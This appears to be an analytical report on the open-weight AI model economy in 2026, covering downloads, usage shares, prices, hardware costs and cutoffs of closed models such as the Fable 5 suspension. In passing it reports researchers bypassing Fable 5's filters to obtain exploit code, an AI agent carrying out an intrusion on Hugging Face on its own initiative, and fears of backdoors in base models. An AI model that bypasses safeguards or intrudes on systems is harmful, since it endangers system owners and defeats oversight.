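If Chinese companies stopped publishing, users would turn first to American models such as Amazon's Ergo, which would roughly double their lag, according to Raschka's figures.

Several American producers have businesses that benefit from free models. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that run them. Its Nemotron models had 30.7 million downloads between August 2025 and late March 2026, more than any other newer American entrant, but Qwen had 942.1 million in total. OpenAI mainly sells closed models, but its handful of open ones had 79 million downloads from July 2025. Its gpt-oss-120b has been unusually popular for its size. Six months after release, it had 20 times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model of similar size had at the same age.

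New Western models followed in the autumn of 2026 from Mistral and two American startups, Reflection and Thinking Machines. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, had built its fine-tuning service on other developers' open weights. Its own model, Inkling-2-Mini, gained 6,921 likes on Hugging Face in 13 days, a record for a Western model. Likes measure attention, though, and Europe's share of new derivatives had already fallen to 4 percent by February.

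Governments and nonprofits are trying to create producers that do not depend on a company's strategy. Mozilla describes how a Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. The model, Apertus, came out in September 2025 with up to 70 billion weights. It uses all of them for every token and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the 6ND formula gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ training operations, almost twice as many as for DeepSeek-V3. Yet V3, released nine months earlier, was clearly stronger on common tests. Public money could already buy as much computation as a leading open model had needed, but the Swiss team was further behind in model design and later training, and had limited itself to data it could publish.

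Ai2's Olmo models, which are similarly open, were downloaded 14.8 million times between August 2025 and March 2026. In 2025, South Korea chose five domestic organisations, including LG AI Research and Naver Cloud, to build competitive national models. In February 2026, three Korean models were trending on Hugging Face at the same time. The Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi released K2-Horizon, which has 375 billion weights. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* lists its score on the Artificial Analysis index as 37.8, compared with 48.6 for GLM-5.3.

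These projects make it unlikely that the world would run out of new open-weight models. They are less likely to replace the leading Chinese models, because a national model that is good at Korean or German can serve its purpose while remaining well behind the frontier.

### Hugging Face and its sale to Nvidia

Nearly all these producers distribute their models through Hugging Face. On 3 September 2026, Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion, which Nvidia's chief executive confirmed in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). A purchase of this size normally needs approval from competition regulators before it can close.

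More than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use Hugging Face, according to Huang, who promises that it will go on hosting models from every developer. He also writes that "NVIDIA compute will not be required" to build on the site or deploy models through it. Xinhua's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for 12.93 bln USD* (2026) reports that Nvidia calls itself the site's largest contributor of open models and data, with more than 500 models. Nvidia would own the main distribution site while competing with the developers who use it and selling chips to many of them. It could favour its own products without removing other developers' models, for example by ranking its own models higher in search results or making the site's tools work best on its chips. Still, Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, so it has a reason to keep the site popular with everyone.

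Hugging Face was already a US company, and so under US jurisdiction, before its sale to an American owner. The US government could have ordered it to remove Chinese models then too.

Hugging Face is also a single target for attackers. Its summer survey describes an attack on the site that it calls the first known case of an AI agent carrying out a sustained intrusion on its own initiative. If an intruder replaced a popular model's files with altered ones, automated software could spread them to thousands of users before anyone noticed.

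Losing the site would be much less serious than losing the producers. Anyone who has a model's files can upload them elsewhere if the licence allows it, and users can check that a copy is exact by comparing its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file, with the one the developer published. Other sites already exist, but the best known, ModelScope, belongs to Alibaba, so a developer who left Nvidia's site for it would be moving to a site owned by the maker of Qwen.

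## Usage data on who gains from open-weight models

Usage data is better than download counts for showing who benefits from open-weight models, but published figures for open models' share range from 11 to 79 percent. The figures differ mainly because some are based on text, some on money and some on people.

### Why usage figures disagree

Vercel, an American company that hosts web applications, runs a gateway that routes customers' requests to models from many developers. Open-weight models' share of the gateway's tokens rose from 11 percent in April 2026 to 29 percent in June, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). Only about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers ran such a model in production in June, so a fairly small group of heavy users probably accounted for much of the volume. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize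 Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) put open-weight models' share in August at 56 percent of tokens but 14 percent of estimated spending. By October their share of tokens had passed 70 percent, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026).

Traffic on OpenRouter shifted in the same direction. According to Mozilla, eight of its ten leading models by tokens in August had open weights, and Chinese developers built seven of those eight. DeepSeek also overtook Google in requests that month, after Google had led for 51 weeks. The broker CLSA estimated that open-weight models earned 29 percent of the revenue on OpenRouter in September, according to 东方财富网's *中国大模型狂揽Token消耗量65% 机构解读反超美国原因* (2026).

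A survey of American companies gave very different results. In November 2025 the investment firm Menlo Ventures questioned 495 people who decide on AI purchases. From their answers, Tully, Redfern and colleagues estimated in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025) that Anthropic received 40 percent of what these companies spent on language models through APIs, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. These three shares add up to the often-repeated 88 percent, which the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) still cited ten months later. Open models had 11 percent, down from 19 percent a year earlier, and Chinese open models had 1 percent. Menlo has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter.

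In May 2026, Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79 percent used open models, 71 percent used closed ones, and half used both. But only 51 percent of those using open models ran them in production, compared with 63 percent for closed models. Multiplying the two rates gives about 40 percent of all surveyed developers running an open model in production and about 45 percent running a closed one.

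| Source and date | What it counts | Open models' share | Whom or what it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel's gateway, August 2026 | Tokens | 56% | Customers who buy directly from a developer or run models themselves |
| Vercel's gateway, August 2026 | Spending at list prices | 14% | The same customers, and any discounts |
| OpenRouter, September 2026 | Revenue | 29% | Most large companies' main contracts, and consumer apps |
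| SlashData and Mozilla, May 2026 | Developers who use them | 79% | Everyone who isn't a developer, and how much each developer uses |
| Tully and colleagues, November 2025 | Estimated API spending by US companies | 11% | Other countries, individuals, and probably models on companies' own machines |

Tokens and money diverge because open models are cheap. If open models handle a share t of the tokens at r times the closed models' average price, their share of spending is

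s = tr / (tr + 1 − t)

Vercel's August figures, which show open-weight models processing 56 percent of tokens and receiving 14 percent of spending, imply that an open-weight token cost about 13 percent as much as a closed one. At that ratio, open models would have to process 89 percent of tokens to receive half of the spending. Token counts are the better guide to how much work could continue without the closed developers, while spending better shows what those developers can still charge for. Token counts also depend on the kind of work. Kimi K3 used about twelve times as many tokens per request as its predecessor K2.5 because customers gave it long agent tasks, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026).

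Neither gateway represents the whole market. OpenRouter's counts exclude developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, companies' own servers and consumer apps, as Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* points out. OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026, or 30 trillion a day. Fireworks, which hosts open models, was by then handling more than 40 trillion a day for its customers' customised models alone, according to Lambert's *How big is the open model economy today?* (2026). Lambert calls all the available measures of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise".

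Gateway users have also chosen a service that makes it easy to change models, so they are unusually likely to switch. In July, Chinese models processed about 58 percent of the tokens that American companies sent through OpenRouter, according to 华尔街见闻's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*. Menlo's 1 percent was eight months older and measured spending, but time and prices alone can't explain such a large difference. Most of it probably comes from who is in each sample.

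### Why buyers paid more for closed models

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) examines use and prices on OpenRouter, where closed models had about 80 percent of usage and 96 percent of revenue in 2025, according to ITPro's *Open source AI models are cheaper than closed source competitors*. Yet open models reached about 90 percent of closed models' performance at release and cost 87 percent less to run, according to MIT Sloan. Moving demand to open models wherever that made sense could have cut average spending by more than 70 percent, or about $25 billion a year worldwide, according to a passage from MIT Sloan's article reposted in Conffab's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?* The $25 billion figure is very rough because Nagle and Yue extrapolated it from a platform with just under 1 percent of the market.

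Paying more may still have been sensible, because an 87 percent discount is worth little when tokens are a small part of the cost of a job. In an invented example, a closed model costs $1 per task and succeeds 90 percent of the time, an open one costs 13 cents and succeeds 80 percent of the time, and each failure costs $50 in staff time. The expected cost per task is then $6 with the closed model and $10.13 with the open one.

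The other obvious explanations, habit and the trouble of switching, fit the 2026 data less well. Changing models on Vercel's gateway takes one line of code, and three in four teams that used it heavily in both June and July changed at least a tenth of their mix of models. Open models' share of spending also rose when better ones arrived, from below 4 percent in April through June to 8.6 percent in July. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 accounted for the entire increase, and customers paid more than eleven times as much per token for these two as for DeepSeek's models. Many buyers seem to have been waiting for an open model that could do the work.

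Running a model is harder than renting one, which probably explains part of the production gap in the developer survey. SlashData argues that money and expertise can't be the obstacle, because large companies would then use open models in production more often than small ones. Closed models' production rate rises from 54 percent at small businesses to 73 percent at large enterprises, while the rate for open models stays between 53 and 57 percent. Mozilla concludes that the problem is tooling, not budget. But infrastructure and computing costs were the most common complaint among open models' users, at 27 percent, followed by security, privacy or compliance concerns at 26 percent. Only 17 percent complained about performance. Large companies have more money for servers but also stricter legal departments, and these opposing effects could keep the rate for open models flat.

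### Prices in 2026

Closed models on OpenRouter's price list cost a median of 5.6 times as much as open ones, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), which compared 358 models released since 2023. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 3.75 to 9.05 times, and the gap has not measurably changed. The comparison doesn't match models by ability, so part of the gap exists because many closed models are better.

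In mid-August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, which Mozilla calls the first list-price rise for an open model. OpenAI cut the price of its flagship model by 80 percent in the same week, according to *中国大模型的集体隐形出海* (王, 2026), a commentary posted on a Chinese blogging platform. 王 attributes the end of very cheap or free models to demand exceeding the supply of computing power and to shareholders wanting a return.

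Other hosts of DeepSeek's models can undercut its new prices, but only down to the running cost (c in the price-ceiling model), which rises when chips are scarce. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reported that the average price per token on Vercel's gateway fell 23.2 percent in August despite DeepSeek's price increase.

The average price fell 13.6 percent in July because customers moved work to cheaper models, including OpenAI's closed GPT-5-Nano. It would have stayed flat if they had kept the same mix of models. Google lost the most share, falling from nearly 40 percent of the gateway's tokens in April to 11 percent in July.

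Anthropic hardly suffered. It collected 65 percent of July's spending on 30 percent of the tokens, and its average price per token rose from 3.4 to 4.4 times the combined average of all other developers. Other developers' customers had moved to cheaper models, and Anthropic's expensive Claude Fable 5 had returned after a suspension, so the rise doesn't show that Anthropic raised its prices. But it suggests that open models had so far limited prices mainly for routine work, as the price-ceiling model predicts.

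### What it takes to run a model

To run a model, a machine needs enough fast memory to hold the model's weights, plus some for the text being processed. At half a byte per weight, a model with 4 billion weights takes up 2 gigabytes and fits on a good phone, and one with 30 billion takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on a consumer graphics card. A data-centre server with eight 80-gigabyte chips has 640 gigabytes, enough for several hundred billion weights. Kimi K3's files total 1.56 terabytes and need three such servers.

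The yearly costs in this table exclude staff costs and use the rental price of $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed in its V3 report. The capability figures come from Mozilla's September comparison and are points below the top score on the Artificial Analysis index.

| Level | Hardware | Rough cost | Points lost | Who can afford it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | The phone itself | Nothing extra | No figure | Most people in rich countries |
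| Laptop or desktop | One consumer graphics card | $1,000 to $3,000 to buy | 23 | Professionals and small organisations |
| One server | 8 data-centre chips | $140,000 a year | 10 | Medium-sized companies, universities, cities |
| Cluster for K3 | 24 data-centre chips | $420,000 a year | About 3 | Large companies, hosts, states |

The boundaries move as hardware improves. A server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips costs more, but it has about 2.3 terabytes of memory and can hold K3 by itself. These are minimum sizes, and a host that serves thousands of customers at once needs many copies of the model.

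The best open model in Mozilla's comparison was only three points behind the closed leader, so a user with one graphics card loses far more capability because of the hardware than because the model is open. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier models from no more than a year earlier. For someone who has to run the model at home, the lag may therefore be closer to a year than to the four months usually reported for open models.

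Owning the hardware is also a waste of money for most users. If a host charges $1 per million tokens (an invented but plausible price), a server that costs $140,000 a year pays for itself only if it processes 140 billion tokens a year, or about 4,400 per second around the clock. An office of 1,000 people who each use 100,000 tokens a day for 250 working days needs 25 billion, which would cost $25,000 from the host. Most users of large open models therefore rent them, and owning a server makes sense mainly for very heavy users and those with confidential data.

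### Citizens

In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in Journal of Democracy, Alex Gladstein, who helps activists use AI through the Human Rights Foundation, imagines a dissident with one night to plan a protest. If she asks ChatGPT or Claude for help, the company can read her questions, a government can demand them, and a rogue employee or a spy can steal them. An open-weight model running on her own laptop doesn't send her questions to anyone. Closed services also generally require a credit card from a trustworthy bank, which Gladstein says excludes billions of people, especially under authoritarian governments.

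Gladstein writes that activists have used AI agents to build apps for the families of jailed dissidents and ways to communicate when the internet goes down. He doesn't say that these projects used local models, though, and he admits that local AI is "still in the early stages". He writes that the models that fit on a phone are too weak to run the personal agents activists need. A dissident could rent a stronger open model from a host, but an ordinary host can read her questions just as OpenAI can. So the privacy Gladstein values is available today mostly with the weaker models, unless somebody she trusts owns a server.

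His claim that no one can stop a person from downloading a model is also too strong. A government that controls the network can block the website, and police can seize a laptop with the conversations still on it. But people can easily carry copies on a memory stick, and a model already on a laptop works without a connection.

Small models are enough for narrower jobs. Mozilla mentions farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis with no signal, and a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with hardly any commercial market. These are threshold tasks, which only require a model that is good enough. When a police force is looking for a dissident, her chances also depend on what the police can do, and they can download the same models and run them on far more chips.

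### Companies and cloud hosts

王 describes three well-known companies that built their own models on Chinese weights in 2026. Most of the details come from that one commentary, although Tully and colleagues reported in 2025 that the coding company Cursor had based an internal model on a Chinese open one.

- **Cursor** released a coding model called Composer 2 in March without naming its base. Within a day a developer found a label in the software that identified it as Kimi K2.5. Cursor's founder said that K2.5 had been the strongest base model the company evaluated and that leaving out the credit was a mistake. Moonshot then confirmed that Cursor had authorised access through Fireworks.
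- **Harvey**, which sells AI to lawyers and counts OpenAI among its investors, trained Kimi K3 further on 150 Nvidia B300 chips for two months. The share of legal tasks that the model completed in full rose from 10.8 to 19.7 percent, at about the same cost per task.
- **Thomson Reuters** spent $40 million on a model for its legal and other professional customers. Its announcement referred only to a strong open-source foundation, and its technology chief later told an interviewer that this was Alibaba's Qwen3.5.

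Harvey's training took about 216,000 chip-hours. At an assumed $5 an hour, that is roughly $1.1 million, which a company valued at $11 billion can easily pay. The finished model failed to complete four in five of the legal tasks, so on this evidence Harvey could not drop its other suppliers. But OpenAI and Anthropic are moving into legal work and programming, where Harvey and Cursor sell their products. A company that buys its main input from a competitor has good reason to want a second source, even if the second source's product is worse.

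Not every large company will use Chinese models. According to 王, AT&T runs about 40 percent of its internal AI queries on Nvidia's open models and says it uses no Chinese ones.

Cloud hosts, which avoid the cost of training, earn money whichever open model is most popular and can drop a model when customers stop using it. OpenRouter, which doesn't need chips, takes a fee of about 5 percent on other companies' models, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*. The payments company Stripe agreed in August to buy it. 王 reports that the developer Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Google and Amazon for up to 30 percent of what they earn from selling its models. If hosts agree to such terms, the running cost c will in effect include a payment to the developer, and open models will limit closed developers' prices a little less.

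### Governments

A state can easily afford the hardware in the table, so the main benefit it gets from open weights is independence from suppliers. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government with the weights "commands the capability on its own terms", because no company can withdraw the model or impose a usage policy on the government, and a supplier's bankruptcy would not cut off access. Grogan's main example is the US government's decision in February 2026 to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Next Web reported in October that the dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

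The maker of an open-weight model can prohibit military or surveillance use in its licence but has little means of enforcing the ban against a state. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at military institutions, had adapted a Llama model to gather and process intelligence, although Meta's licence prohibited military use. Days later Meta opened Llama to American defence and security agencies. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that a group of users, probably in China, had asked ChatGPT to help debug a tool for monitoring protests on social media, and that the tool appeared to run on Llama. These reports don't show how widely governments use open models for surveillance, and agencies that do so have good reason to keep it secret.

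Cheap models suit surveillance well because once a model is good enough at flagging suspicious messages, a better one adds little. Suppose a million people each write 1,000 tokens a day, and a government's running cost is 20 cents per million tokens (again an invented price). Reading everything would cost $200 a day. A closed provider could cut off such a customer if it noticed. Gladstein writes that activists need AI because authoritarian states have it, but open weights are available to both sides, and the state also has the data, the servers and the police.

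Holding the weights doesn't make a government independent of whoever trained them. According to 王, Senator Tom Cotton warned in July 2026 that defence contractors were using Cursor to write software for the Pentagon and that the Chinese model underneath could contain a backdoor, though he didn't claim to have found one. Hrant Kostanyan, whose employer, Reflection, makes open-weight models, concludes in a World Economic Forum article that countries should produce their own.

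### Access without computing power, data or customers

Open-weight models can give buyers more bargaining power over price, even if the buyers never use them. A company that can credibly threaten to move its work to GLM-5.3 should get a better price from Anthropic or OpenAI, provided that GLM-5.3 can do the work. The company doesn't need its own chips as long as several hosts compete to rent it the model.

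Competing with the AI companies takes much more than downloading a model's weights, because everyone can download the same ones. Any advantage has to come from what a company adds to them, such as Thomson Reuters' 150 years of court decisions and legislation or Cursor's base of paying programmers. A startup with neither can enter the market more cheaply, but so can all its rivals.

Distribution may be the hardest of these to get. Tully and colleagues found that companies buy 76 percent of their AI applications ready-made. They estimated that American companies spent $7.2 billion in 2025 on general assistants such as ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude for Work and Microsoft Copilot. The employees who use these products never choose a model, so a better open-weight model on Hugging Face doesn't help them until somebody puts it into a product they already use. When Cursor switched to Kimi, its customers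 did not know whose model they were using, and Cursor decided how much of the saving to pass on.

For this reason, the largest gains in 2026 probably went to companies that already had customers and specialised data, and to the hosts that served them. States gained freedom from their suppliers' conditions. Most citizens gained as consumers of cheaper services, whose owners can still change the terms. The few who run a model themselves gain privacy and control, but they have to accept a model much less capable than the one their government can run.

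## Cases in which users lost access to closed models

The owner of a closed model can stop serving it, and a government can order the owner to do so. Italy's privacy regulator forced ChatGPT offline there in 2023. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its best models worldwide.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use, and its filters blocked many cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and was available only to selected members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software.

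On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department restricting access to two of its models, including Fable 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, even its own foreign employees in the United States. The department threatened criminal charges in the letter, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. The letter did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both for everyone. It announced this the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

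The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's filters and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this revealed no unusual capability, because Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit. If so, foreigners could already get these particular results from a Chinese model that Washington did not control. The government may have worried more about what a broader bypass would expose. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to, according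 to S&P Global (2026).

The Commerce Department treated remote use of a model as an export. Mayer Brown calls this novel because the department had told companies in three advisory opinions since 2009 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

Access came back in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted listed organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next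 day.

The return had conditions, which Sobhan (2026) lists in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* from a letter that Reuters saw. Anthropic had to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. The restored service also had a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it stopped harmless coding requests more often, and these then went to Opus 4.8.

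Foreign organisations waited longer for Mythos 5. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that institutions in about 15 countries had received Mythos through Glasswing. On 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for international partners.

### Where Fable's users went

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) tracked 297 developers through public pull requests (proposed code changes) that carried a Claude label. Most moved to another Claude model.

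| Period | Share of labelled pull requests naming Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| First three days on sale | 82.3% |
| Suspension | 0.9% |
| 2 to 15 July, after its return | 26.9% |

During the suspension, 74.6 percent of the labels named Opus 4.8. The last row understates Fable's recovery, because a third of the July labels named no model, and most of those came from one developer. Fable's share of the pull requests that named a model was about 41 percent. Anthropic had also limited how much of a subscription customers could use on Fable.

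Losing Fable hardly affected how much work these developers finished. They opened 5.0 pull requests a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before Fable's release. The share merged into a project within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable (95 percent confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3). This is a weak measure of quality, since developers merged 95 percent of a sample of these pull requests themselves. Opus 4.8 scored about 11 points lower than Fable on a standard coding benchmark, but the gap barely showed in everyday work, probably because most of these tasks were well within the older model's ability.

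The labels cannot show who left Claude altogether. The best evidence on that is *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an analysis of OpenRouter traffic published on a personal website. Anthropic's share of that traffic fell from 20.7 percent in the week of Fable's release to 17.6 percent in the last full week of the suspension, while Z.AI's rose to 6.7 percent. *Quantitative Analysis* concludes that Z.AI's GLM models took most of the share Anthropic lost.

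That conclusion is too strong. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days into the suspension, and a strong new model at a tenth of Fable's price would have gained users anyway. The site's table also lists Z.AI's earlier share as zero, although the site's daily figures for the older GLM-5.1 imply nearly 2 percent. Anthropic's weekly traffic during the suspension was 5.63 trillion tokens, still higher than the roughly 4.6 trillion in the week before Fable came out.

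Some users chose another closed provider. On 12 July Willison (2026) wrote that OpenAI was winning customers because nobody knew how long Fable would stay in Anthropic's subscriptions. According to Gordon, Japan's government suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with cyber defence.

The June order was a mild test of dependence on closed models. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few companies had built anything around it, and the order did not affect the second-best Claude model. Organisations that used Mythos for security work lost the most because they had no such substitute. Open weights also helped them least, since GLM-5.2 was far behind even the April version of Mythos at building exploits.

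### Rivals, excluded countries and vetted users

Providers also cut off customers for commercial reasons. In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew most of the direct Claude capacity it sold to Windsurf, a maker of coding software, with less than a week's notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf rushed to find capacity from other hosts and let users connect with their own Anthropic accounts. The purchase fell through, another startup bought Windsurf in July, and Anthropic restored access. An open-weight model would have protected Windsurf from the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI, but Windsurf's customers wanted to use Claude.

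Other users lost access because of where they were based or who owned them. OpenAI had never officially served China, but many Chinese developers used its API until it began blocking their traffic in July 2024. Alibaba and Zhipu, now Z.AI, offered them free tokens and help with switching. In September 2025 Anthropic, which already restricted access by location, also barred companies more than half owned by firms from unsupported countries such as China, wherever those companies operated. Customers like these normally use open-weight models and domestic services, and can reach the closed American models only through resellers.

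Limiting a model to vetted users from the start has a similar effect, except that outsiders have no access to lose. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026. In June, at the government's request, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners. The wider release followed in July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article. People outside these groups could wait for an open-weight equivalent. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview after about four months, during which the vetted users could look for flaws that nobody else could find.

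### Retired models

Users most often lose access to closed models through routine retirement. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) analyses 22 retirements by three providers. The median time from release to retirement was 16.45 months, and 17 of the 22 models lasted less than two years. The retirement date can depend on the seller. For example, Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.7 from its own service on 19 February 2026, while Google's cloud kept it longer.

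Hosts retire open-weight models too. Groq, a company that sells inference, recommended that users of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B move to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. On 50 cases that each model had to approve or decline, the replacement reversed 19 decisions (38 percent), 18 of them from approve to decline. When the same model judged the same case three times, its decision varied in only about 2 percent of cases. The two models ran with different limits on answer length and different reasoning settings, so the comparison is not clean. A user who wanted to keep the old behaviour could still take Llama's weights to another host or run them privately, which no customer could do with Sonnet 3.7.

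A stored model can also help someone who later has to explain a decision. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep certain documents for ten years. It does not require them to keep the model available, so an investigator may have the documents but no way to test how the model would have treated a slightly different case.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

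A few months before the US government used a closed supplier to cut off foreigners, it had worried about depending on one itself. The Pentagon wanted to use the AI it bought "for any lawful purpose", which would have overridden Anthropic's limits on weapons and surveillance. When Anthropic refused the terms, President Trump ordered all federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using its models (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers who might let an adversary sabotage or spy on military systems. Defence contractors could no longer use Claude for government contracts.

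The government relied on two laws, which Grogan identifies as one on defence procurement and one on federal IT security. Anthropic challenged the designations in court. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

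The majority's reasoning could apply to any closed supplier that keeps control of its model and disagrees with the government about its use. Open weights would remove most of that risk, for the reasons Grogan gives, though a flaw hidden in the original training could remain. A state as rich as the United States can also require a closed developer to install its weights on government servers and give up control of that copy. Smaller states and ordinary companies rarely have the bargaining power to do this.

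### Open weights as insurance against a cutoff

Downloading a model is only the first step in preparing for a cutoff. A user who wants to keep working needs four things:

1. **A stored copy.** The user saves the weights, the software that runs them and the licence, and checks the files against the developer's published hash. Even Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes fit on an ordinary external drive.
2. **Hardware.** The user owns enough chips or has a contract with a host. Finding a host after the cutoff may be difficult, because other customers of the same provider will be looking too.
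3. **A tested switch.** The user regularly sends some real work to the fallback model and repairs whatever breaks.
4. **Acceptable quality.** The model does the essential work well enough, even if the closed model does it better.

Missing any of them can make the rest useless. Whether the whole arrangement is worth its cost depends on the expected loss it prevents. For each kind of cutoff, let p be its probability in a given year, d its length in days, l the loss per day without a fallback, and a the share of that loss the fallback avoids. Readiness pays for itself, on average, if its yearly cost C satisfies

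C < Σ p × d × l × a

Suppose a company loses $50,000 for each day without a model. All the figures in this example are invented except the $140,000 for a server, which comes from the earlier estimate of rental costs. Each year, there is a 10 percent chance that the company's provider becomes unavailable for 20 days, which would cost $1 million, and a 1 percent chance that the company loses every closed American model for 100 days, which would cost $5 million. The expected yearly losses are $100,000 from the first risk and $50,000 from the second.

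| Fallback | Yearly cost | Loss avoided if one provider fails | Loss avoided if all closed American models go | Expected saving | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second closed American provider | $20,000 | 90% | 0% | $90,000 | $70,000 |
| Open model through hosts | $30,000 | 80% | 50% | $105,000 | $75,000 |
| Open model on a reserved server | $170,000 | 80% | 80% | $120,000 | −$50,000 |

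The hosted model avoids only half the loss in a broad cutoff because some hosts might be American or overloaded. The reserved server costs $140,000, plus $30,000 for testing.

A second closed provider does nearly as well as the hosted open model here, because most of the expected loss comes from one supplier failing alone. That fits June, when many people switched to another closed model. Open weights help most when every closed supplier is subject to the same government. The server costs $140,000 more than the hosts and would avoid another 30 percent of a $5 million loss in a broad cutoff, so it is the better choice only if the yearly chance of such a cutoff is above about 9.3 percent.

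These averages leave out two reasons to own the hardware. A company that would go bankrupt after losing $5 million may sensibly pay more than its expected loss, as people do for fire insurance. And if the server already does routine work every day, only the spare capacity counts as the cost of insurance, so a foreign bank that handles confidential records on its own machines might get most of its protection for little extra money.

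The estimate for *a* matters at least as much as the probabilities. Hua's results suggest it could be high for everyday programming, since moving down from Fable to Opus 4.8 made little difference. But GLM-5.2, the best open-weight coding model at the time, did worse than Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private coding test. For an organisation that used Mythos to find flaws nobody else could, *a* might have been close to zero.

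### Why a stored model may not be enough

A stored copy stays the same while closed models improve. If the closed frontier's time horizon doubles every 5.5 months, as Mozilla estimates, closed models will be able to handle tasks about 4.5 times as long after a year. A security team would therefore need to replace its copy often, so it depends on someone continuing to publish newer open-weight models. The licence may also restrict the company's use of the model in a commercial product.

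Companies that host open-weight models can receive some of the same government orders as closed providers. Mayer Brown warns that if remote use of a model counts as an export, any company selling AI-driven cloud products could receive a letter like Anthropic's. Foreign users of an American host might then lose access to an open-weight model through that host but would still be free to run their own copy. They would need chips for that, and the US government controls exports of the best ones. A company could keep using the chips it already had, but might be unable to replace them or add more.

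Switching is also harder for agents than for simple requests. An agent's instructions, tools and error checks may all depend on one model's habits. Small differences add up over a long task. If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time, it completes 50 steps without an error about 61 percent of the time. At 97 percent per step, that falls to 22 percent. (These rates are invented, and real agents can often correct their mistakes.)

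Switching models can also change the cost. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens where GPT-5.5 used 16,000, so a company moving from GPT-5.5 to GLM-5.2 would need more than twice the capacity its old token counts suggested. A short test on a few prompts would probably miss this. The company would have to run whole jobs on the fallback with the closed model switched off, and repeat the test whenever it changed the agent.

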